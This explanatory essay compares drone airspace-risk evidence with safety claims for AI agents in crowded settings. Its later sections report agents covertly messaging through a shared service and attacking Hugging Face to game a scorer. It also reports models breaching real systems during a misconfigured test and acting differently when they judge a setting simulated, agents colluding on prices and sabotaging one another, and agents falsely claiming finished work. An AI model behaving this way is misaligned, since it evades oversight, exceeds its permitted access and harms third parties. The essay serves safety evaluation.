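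Companies can fix such problems once they appear, but *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that a software update has not always solved the problem.

### Deaths, snow and freeways

Waymo now has enough data to show a large reduction in injury crashes, including those involving pedestrians and cyclists. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars had collided with only three cyclists, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate. With five times the mileage, Waymo had nine cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected, which implies a reduction of roughly 74% to 94%.

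Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are rarer, but the difference is still clear. Waymo counts about three, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes there over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

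Waymo's fatal crash rate remains uncertain. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because a two-car crash counts twice. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

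Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had none or one, that would show an improvement at the usual 95% level, but two would not. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, and says it has driven too few miles to compare them statistically. The title of Zipper's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) is still fair for deaths, but not for injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

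More miles in the same places would not fill every gap in the data. None of the five cities gets much snow, so Waymo's 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in it. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin driving without a human behind the wheel in Denver, where it snows every winter. The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo's researchers have already published human crash rates for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, so they will have a benchmark once Waymo has driven enough freeway miles.

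### Why aircraft are harder to measure

Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours, if they averaged 25 miles an hour. That is only about four times as long as Air Force Reapers had flown by 2021. Yet Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, while the Reaper has no confirmed accidental collision with another aircraft. Roads are crowded almost everywhere taxis are useful, so even Chandler gave Waymo regular practice with other traffic.

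Minor crashes on the road are also common and survivable. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. Engineers can study these collisions and correct the software before someone gets hurt, whereas even a light collision in the air can bring down an aircraft. But minor crashes are useful warnings only if they have the same causes as serious ones, and being hit from behind at a red light reveals little about how a car would respond to a child running into the road.

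A car can usually stop when its software is unsure what to do. A drone can't always do that safely, especially a fixed-wing drone, which must keep moving to stay airborne. Stopping solves most problems on a quiet road, but on a busy one the stopped car may become an obstacle, as one did for the ambulance crew in Austin.

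## What is known about AI agents in narrow and crowded settings

The nearest equivalent of airspace density for an AI agent is the number of things that can affect the agent, or that it can affect, while it works. These include other agents, the people who send it requests, the tools it can use, any text someone has written to mislead it, and the kinds of task it receives. An agent that sorts one person's invoices on a computer with no internet connection is like the drone over the ranch. It becomes like the drone over the suburb when its owner gives it an email account and a company credit card, and hundreds of strangers start writing to it, some of them trying to get the card number.

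These kinds of density can increase independently. A customer-service agent may handle thousands of users without ever interacting with another agent, while a coding agent may share its files with 40 other agents and never deal with a customer. A good record in one of these jobs would be poor evidence of how well an agent would perform in the other.

As in a fleet of drones, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents, so 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs. These pairs can interact only if the agents have a way to reach one another. If they share a noticeboard, one agent can reach the other 1,199 with a single post.

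Large deployments can reveal new failures through repetition or through interaction between agents. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, while a service that handles a million requests a day would produce one such answer a day on average, even if no agent ever met another. Other failures require interaction. Price-fixing, for example, takes at least two sellers, so a million tests of one seller would never produce it. Running more tests of single agents, or extrapolating well from existing ones, can therefore help with failures that come from repetition but not with those that require interaction.

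### Predicting rare failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied repeated requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. A single test would almost certainly record a refusal. Testers can detect the one-in-10,000 chance of compliance by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. Like a near miss, it measures how close a test came to failing.

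The more requests people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this worsening follows a fairly regular pattern, which is easiest to see by counting the zeros in the odds. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the number of zeros shrinks by about the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| Requests | Zeros in the odds | Chance that the worst request works |
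|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

Testers who had seen only the first two rows could predict the other two. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given value falls roughly linearly as that value rises. A line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test and then extended.

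One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to estimate the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones.

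The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on (geometric) average. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. But a smaller experiment that accepted any answer containing a key word also gave good forecasts.

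A second set of tests was closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, which told a model to act as, for example, a medical assistant or a salesperson. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does with real tools.

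The method assumes that requests in the test and in deployment come from the same mix, so it can't predict failures in a crowded setting from tests in a low-density one. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the mix, and they point out that attackers adapt their requests to the model and that people put more capable models to new uses. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, although popular models receive billions of requests.

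### What changes when there are more agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, where agents share a goal but get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at someone else's expense. It also lists seven factors that contribute to such failures, including network effects and differences in what each agent knows. All three kinds of failure depend on density, since none can happen to an agent that is alone.

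The cleanest experiment on numbers is by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five encounters. The game continues until nearly everyone uses the same word. With OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", a single agent with no memories had almost no preference, but groups did:

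| Agents in the group | Games that ended with "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The gas model can't explain why group size affected the result, because each agent had about the same number of encounters per round whatever the size of the group. Luck in the first few encounters often decides the result in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight tendency in how the model reacts to its memories decides the result every time.

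Group size can even reverse the result. A single agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. All the agents in a group ran the same model and any two could interact, and a shared preference for a word is very different from an accident. The experiment shows that group size can matter a great deal, but not that larger groups are more dangerous.

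A news release from City St George's, the London university where Flint works, concludes that no amount of testing single agents will reveal such outcomes. That is a little too strong even for this study, because Flint and colleagues simulated their large groups using tests of single agents. They showed the model each possible set of memories, recorded how likely it was to pick each word, and had a computer play out the encounters. They could do this because two words and five remembered encounters allow only 1,365 sets of memories. An agent with an inbox and a web browser has far too many possible sets to list.

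Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes all three kinds of failure among agents running Claude, the company's family of models:

- In a test of miscoordination, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117.
- In a test of conflict, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. They soon began sabotaging one another.
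- In a pricing game, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices by watching a public list.

Newer models handled some of this much better. In the sabotage experiment, 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. With the two older models, the share of code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 avoided this mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

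One agent can also outperform a group whose members have to pool what they know. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts shared by all four pointed to the wrong answer, and the right answer depended on facts that only one agent had. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

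### Teams and single agents on the same task

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team running the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits, and were based on cases in which US agencies had punished companies. The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news articles, where false stories attracted more readers, and software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a tight budget.

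Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, 78% of the gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

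In the business teams, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. An agent working alone could see the whole problem and, in the business tasks, always considered the ethics.

The gap depended heavily on the model. This table gives the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

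| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The newer model almost closed the gap on two kinds of task. On the third, it improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Agents that behave well alone therefore may not behave well in a team, though a team won't necessarily behave worse. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 ways of organising a team of 3 to 16 agents, and the gap varied little between them.

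More agents aren't always more effective either. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) tested 180 arrangements of agents and found that working together helped greatly on tasks that agents could split into parallel parts but hurt on tasks that had to be done step by step.

Other research has added people instead of agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, in both friendly and hostile ways, with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, stored files and control of a computer. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another, and several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, and it had no quieter setting for comparison. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers a more controlled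 setting, a simulated market in which agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade.

### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the records over six days at OpenAI's offices. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied them with software. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

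Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

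A test with one agent could have revealed part of this. An agent with an impossible task would probably still have tried to cheat, and might have explored the software service, but it would have had no other agents to write to. In May, during training, one agent left a note on the service asking for a file it couldn't find. On an otherwise empty system, a note like that is harmless and easy to dismiss.

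The number of agents and the interaction between them probably both contributed to the attack. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A trial with ten agents would have a 0.1% chance of including such an agent, while a trial with 20,000 would have an 86% chance. Once a board exists, other agents can find it without having the idea themselves. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board.

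METR thinks the agents together achieved things that similar agents would probably not have managed alone, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, which a lone agent would have no reason to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise says that the agents became more capable by using methods that others had posted. METR is less sure how hard each step was, because it ran no comparison with lone agents. It also relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

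OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents. The messages should have been less unexpected than the other two, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving them for one another since May. In late June, staff traced unusual network activity to agents using the software service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of these messages at the time.

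The agents were meant to be isolated, but they could reach a shared service and used it to turn a sparse setting into a crowded one. If the isolation had worked, there would have been no message board and no attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have learned much less about how its agents behave in a group. The test would still have been good evidence about agents that are alone.

The attack is also a poor guide to how often OpenAI's customers will see such behaviour. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems they should leave alone. Even with that reduction, 100 times as many runs would lead to about as many break-ins.

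### A simulation connected to the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

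In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty setup. It now also blames the models for acting recklessly and for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

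Each of these incidents involved a single agent, so finding the problem did not require testing with more agents. A perfectly closed test would have hidden it, however. The exercise was to break into every machine within reach, which is as harmless in a closed simulation as the faulty altimeter was over the ranch. Anthropic says it had never run a test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

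The behaviour looks far rarer when failures are counted per hour than when they are counted per encounter. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model attacked real systems, or one in 69 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no occasion to do so. When Anthropic simulated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the transcripts come from many models and the 80% applies to one model in one scenario.

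Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30% of the recreated tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Such behaviour can therefore reach the real world through deliberate as well as accidental connections.

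### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

The gas model assumes that aircraft meet by chance, but agents can look for one another. During the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. In the next three hours, the number of agents rose to 76, which doubled the number of possible pairs, but they posted only 765 messages. Later, when one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. The number of interactions seems to have depended more on what the agents were trying to do than on how many there were, so counting agents is a less reliable way to estimate exposure than counting aircraft.

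Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. If ten independent reviewers each miss one fault in ten, all ten will miss the same fault only once in ten billion times, but ten copies that always miss the same faults will still miss one in ten. Delivery drones also tend to make the same mistakes, as when two hit the same crane in Tolleson, but pilots of light aircraft mostly don't. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run different models.

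A third difference is that a model may behave differently in a staged encounter if it classifies the encounter as a test, while a drone's software normally behaves the same whether or not an encounter is staged. In Anthropic's recreated tests, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the cases it classifies as simulated and in none of the cases it classifies as real. If it misclassifies one in ten real cases as simulated, it will attack in 3% of real cases. A model that behaves well only because it classifies a situation as a test would fail more often in real use than in tests.

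When Anthropic edited a Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's stated belief that it is in a simulation may therefore not determine its behaviour.

Software has a great advantage over physical systems because its trials are easy to repeat. A developer can start 10,000 agents from the same point and vary one detail at a time, whereas nobody can fly 10,000 copies of a drone past the same helicopter. Anthropic did this on a smaller scale with its transcripts. Many agents therefore fall under the exception that Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that are quick to test, at least when the task is short, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work.

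The advantage shrinks when the failure is of a group rather than a single agent, because a run with 1,200 interacting agents then counts as only one trial. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 such trials without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of groups fail, which means running 360,000 agents. Smaller groups would take less compute, but some effects in the word game appeared only at a certain size, so testers can't assume that 12 agents will behave like 1,200.

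## What a safety claim from a sparse setting may say

Aviation regulators faced this problem before AI developers did. They specify traffic density in each permission, so a drone approved for empty airspace needs separate approval for busy airspace.

### Air-risk classes

Much of Europe uses a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, and Britain has its own version. SORA comes from JARUS, a forum of experts from dozens of national aviation authorities. An operator who wants to inspect a power line, for example, describes that one operation and places its airspace in one of four classes. The class then sets how well the drone must avoid other aircraft, as a risk ratio (near misses with avoidance divided by near misses without it):

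| Air-risk class | Typical airspace | Highest risk ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|
| a | Reserved for the drone, or so awkward that crewed aircraft stay away | No requirement |
| b | Below 500 feet over countryside, outside controlled airspace | 0.66 |
| c | Below 500 feet over towns or in controlled airspace | 0.33 |
| d | Above 500 feet in controlled airspace, or near a major airport | 0.1 |

SORA's target is fewer than one collision per ten million flight hours where pilots avoid each other by looking out, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart.

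In the gas-model example, the ranch has too much traffic to meet even the easier target if nobody takes avoiding action. The drone would have a collision every 424,000 hours, so traffic would have to be about 24 times thinner. If pilots avoid the drone only one time in ten, the drone must avoid about 95% of the aircraft on a collision course with it. Over the suburb, which has twenty times the traffic, it must avoid 99.8%. To show these rates at the usual 95% confidence level, the operator would need 62 encounters without a failure for the ranch and about 1,270 for the suburb.

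Approval in class a does not depend on the drone's own ability to avoid aircraft, so a long clean record in that class is not evidence that the drone can avoid them.

### Air that crewed aircraft avoid

JARUS first described atypical airspace, part of class a, as airspace where normal crewed aircraft cannot go. It later revised that description because this airspace is mostly open to everyone, but pilots tend to avoid it. Britain's CAA calls it an atypical air environment and expects "a greatly reduced number of conventionally piloted aircraft" there. One of its examples is the air within 15 metres of a railway line.

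A drone inspecting the track there will hardly ever meet a helicopter, but it will have cables, bridges and trees all around it. A permission based on the absence of aircraft is no evidence about the risk of hitting wires, as Amazon's drones did in Waco and Huntington Woods.

The CAA gave examples of atypical environments but no calculation to support them. Researchers have since supplied one for the air over British towns. Pilots flying by sight there must stay at least 300 metres above the highest nearby obstacle, except to take off or land. Over open country the minimum is 150 metres, and Britain allows more exceptions to it. There may therefore be fewer crewed aircraft flying low over a suburb than over farmland, where crop-sprayers work.

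The researchers recorded more than 33,000 hours of aircraft position signals at two city centres and one rural site. They found each aircraft's lowest height over a built-up area, then estimated how often a drone would collide with an aircraft if neither took avoiding action. Near runways the risk peaked at about 50 metres, where aircraft were landing or taking off. In controlled airspace, a drone would meet the target of one collision per ten million hours up to more than 200 metres, provided it stayed out of a strip 5 km long and 1 km wide at each runway end and kept 500 metres from helicopter landing sites. Outside controlled airspace, the researchers had similar confidence only up to 100 metres, and only if the drone avoided the whole restricted zone around each aerodrome.

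By default, SORA puts low-altitude airspace over towns in a busier class than low-altitude airspace over countryside, so these measurements favour the operator. Operators can argue for a less busy class if they can show that local traffic is lighter than the default class implies.

The figures are less reliable at the low heights that matter, because hills and buildings block signals from low aircraft. In addition, at most 78% of the aircraft that routinely use British airspace send signals at all. If the rest flew in the same places, the true risk would be only about 1.3 times the measured one, but they may well fly lower and further from airports. The researchers expect their estimate for the rural site to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. They also want permanent ground receivers to keep recording all traffic, so that when an approval relies on empty airspace, someone can check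 that it stays empty.

### Part 108

American drone operators need case-by-case waivers for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would replace many of these waivers with a standard procedure, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. It missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 that President Trump had set by executive order, according to DroneXL (2026). Congress's deadline is 7 December 2026. As of 3 December, the final rule had been under White House review since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

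According to DroneXL, the most contested part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone. The exceptions Ryan lists are for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the airspace around busy and medium-sized airports, or over places in the FAA's highest class of population density. In those cases, the drone would presumably have to yield even to an aircraft that does not broadcast.

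Over open country, a drone could fly with little more than a receiver for position signals. Pilots without a transmitter would have a duty to yield, but they can yield only if they see the drone, and in the staged flights over Mississippi they saw it less than half the time. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from the small number of aircraft in the area.

A drone could build an excellent record under this arrangement without ever having to detect an aircraft that was not broadcasting. It would need that ability from its first flight in one of the excepted areas.

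In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on which aircraft should yield and how aircraft should make themselves visible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

### Asking for data while refusing flights

Suppose an operator has flown 5,000 hours over a ranch without a failure and applies to fly over a suburb. One view is that this record supports a safety claim only about the ranch, so the regulator should ask for evidence from somewhere like the suburb. The mathematics of failure-free records mostly supports this view.

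The opposing view appears in the National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), a report by an expert committee. The committee describes a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which a regulator demands data while forbidding the flights that would produce them. It found that fear of making a mistake too often made the FAA overly conservative about drones, and that the agency rewarded staff who avoided risk even when they went too far. It argued that the FAA should compare the risks of drones with risks that people already accept. For example, the FAA lets airliners fly even though birds can bring one down.

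Refusing to allow a flight can also lead to deaths or financial losses that aviation statistics don't include. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the FAA refused to let a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, fly over the disaster area, although it was fuelled and ready. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the agency let railways, insurers and the Red Cross use drones to survey the damage.

The committee also traced the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours to its origins. Engineers started from about one catastrophic accident per million, assumed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, and divided by 100 possible failure conditions:

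1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The National Academies call each of these numbers a supposition, and the figure of a hundred failure conditions is hard to check for a new kind of aircraft. A drone has no one on board, so a regulator who applies the airliner figure to drones may demand far more safety than the danger justifies.

The National Academies committee did not think the first version of SORA solved the problem either, because experts still had to rate probability and harm on scales such as low, medium and high, and such ratings cannot properly be multiplied or divided. It recommended comparing risks until there were enough operational data to calculate them. The later version uses numerical risk ratios, but an operator may still choose the class from a description of the airspace without counting any traffic.

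The committee is persuasive about the downsides of refusing, but more flying over the ranch would not produce the missing data. To learn about avoidance, the regulator has to allow flights in somewhat busier airspace or ask for staged encounters.

### What each stage should measure

The FAA describes its approach as "phased" and "incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. According to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), the FAA granted the first exemptions for commercial drones in 2014, issued a general rule for small drones in 2016, allowed flights over people and at night in 2021, and granted exemptions for flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2023. The BEYOND programme tested harder operations until 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes the programme's second phase,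 which covers airports, controlled airspace and flights across borders.

These stages are divided by type of permission, so it is hard to tell how much busier each one was. Night flights may involve fewer encounters with aircraft than day flights, while flights over people mainly change what a falling drone can hit. A stage is more informative if the operator and regulator define it by the number of encounters they expect.

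For example, a drone that has passed 300 staged encounters without a failure probably fails in at most 1% of them. The regulator allows it a stage of 300 hours in air where another aircraft would pass within 500 feet every 10 hours. Over those 30 encounters, the drone would probably fail at most 0.3 times on average. By the gas model, about one such pass in 930 would be a collision, so the chance of a collision during the stage is at most about 1 in 3,000. A fleet of 100 drones that each flew 3,000 hours in the same air would have 30,000 encounters, and the upper limit on the chance of a collision, based on the same evidence, would be more than one in four. The regulator can therefore approve the small stage and refuse the large one without contradicting itself.

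Thirty encounters without a failure would lower the bound only from 1% to 0.9%, so the stage is mainly useful for checking the assumptions behind the approval. Radar or ground receivers should count the encounters, because a drone cannot log an aircraft it failed to detect. If radar shows 30 encounters and the drone's log shows 28, the two missing from the log deserve the closest study. If radar shows 60, the traffic model was wrong and the next stage should wait.

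Investigators should also record why each close pass occurred, which software was running, and how often two aircraft arrived together. They should record engine and battery failures in the same log as a control group.

The parties need to agree in advance on what stops the expansion. One failure in the 30 encounters would not be surprising, because a drone that fails 1% of the time has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30. But the failure would raise the bound to about 1.4%, so a regulator who required 1% should hold the drone at that stage until there was more evidence. Without a rule fixed beforehand, the operator could easily explain away the failure as bad luck.

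### From "no serious failures" to a usable claim

AI developers can state their evidence in the same way. Suppose a company says that its invoice-sorting agent had "no serious failures in 10,000 tasks". By the rule of three, that rules out more than about 3 failures per 10,000 tasks, provided that future tasks come from the same mix. The company then wants to connect the agent to email and to other companies' agents. In this invented example, its logs show what the agent met in testing:

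| What the agent met | Times in 10,000 test tasks | Highest failure chance the record allows | Expected times in 10,000 tasks in the new job | Failures the record allows in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice whose amounts conflict | 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 3 |
| Request to pay a new bank account | 60 | 4.9% | 200 | 10 |
| Text written to mislead the agent | 3 | 63% | 100 | 63 |
| Message from another agent | 0 | No limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |

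The original claim was sound for the old job. In the new one, the same record is consistent with as many as 76 failures per 10,000 tasks from the first three rows alone, and it sets no limit on failures from the fourth. The company might reasonably expect far fewer.

Staged encounters would help most in the third row. If testers write 600 misleading messages and the agent handles them all correctly, the bound falls from 63% to 0.5%, which means at most about one failure every 20,000 tasks in the new job. But fraudsters will write different messages, so the 0.5% applies only to messages like the testers'. In the fourth row, the company would have to run groups of agents together and count each run as one trial.

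After the staged tests, the company could make a stronger claim for the old job:

> Version 4.2 of the agent sorts invoices for one customer at a time, without internet access, and prepares payments for a person to approve. Testers found no serious failure in 10,000 tasks between March and May. With 95% confidence for each figure, the agent fails on at most 0.2% of invoices with conflicting amounts, 4.9% of requests to pay a new account, and 0.5% of messages like the 600 that testers wrote to mislead it. Nobody has tested it alongside other agents or in languages other than English. This claim lapses if the model, its instructions or its tools change, if it starts receiving outside email, or if misleading messages exceed ten per 10,000 tasks.

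The 4.9% figure looks worse than "no serious failures", although both come from the same record. A company that has to publish the figure has good reason to stage a few hundred more requests.

If each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 15%. To be 95% confident in all three at once, the company should replace the 3 in the rule of three with 4.1. It should also check how well its testers notice failures, since agents sometimes report finishing work they have not done. If testers catch only half of the serious failures, the small bounds double.

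No list of encounters will be complete, but the log can be used to estimate roughly how much is missing. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the log contains 2,000 unusual events and six of them were the only one of their kind, the next unusual event has about a 0.3% chance of being a new kind. This works only while events keep coming from the same mix, so the estimate would not apply to messages from strangers if the agent were later given an email account.

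### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Some developers already limit their claims in this way. According to a review by METR (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this conclusion also held for future models "within a specified scope of applicability". Such a scope is useful if outsiders can tell when a new model falls outside it.

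Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the previous report had rated this risk "very low". The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that capabilities change suddenly as models grow, that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment appears only in certain contexts. Such context-dependent misalignment would be a latent failure mode of the kind that a quiet setting hides.

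Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

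Limited capability protects people much as an empty sky does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attempts serious harm on one occasion in 100 and succeeds in one attempt in 10,000. It then causes harm on one occasion in a million, so a record of 100,000 occasions would probably contain no harm. If the next model tries just as often but succeeds in one attempt in ten, harm becomes a thousand times as common. The earlier record would not reveal this risk unless it also included failed attempts, much as aviation records include near misses.

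METR's agreement therefore depends on a condition that can stop holding with each new model. Anthropic has released several models since July, including Claude Opus 5, and the conclusion does not automatically extend to them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even a month is now a long delay between the date a report covers and its publication.

A safety claim can depend on a condition that is close to no longer holding, as the case of automated research shows. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models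 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

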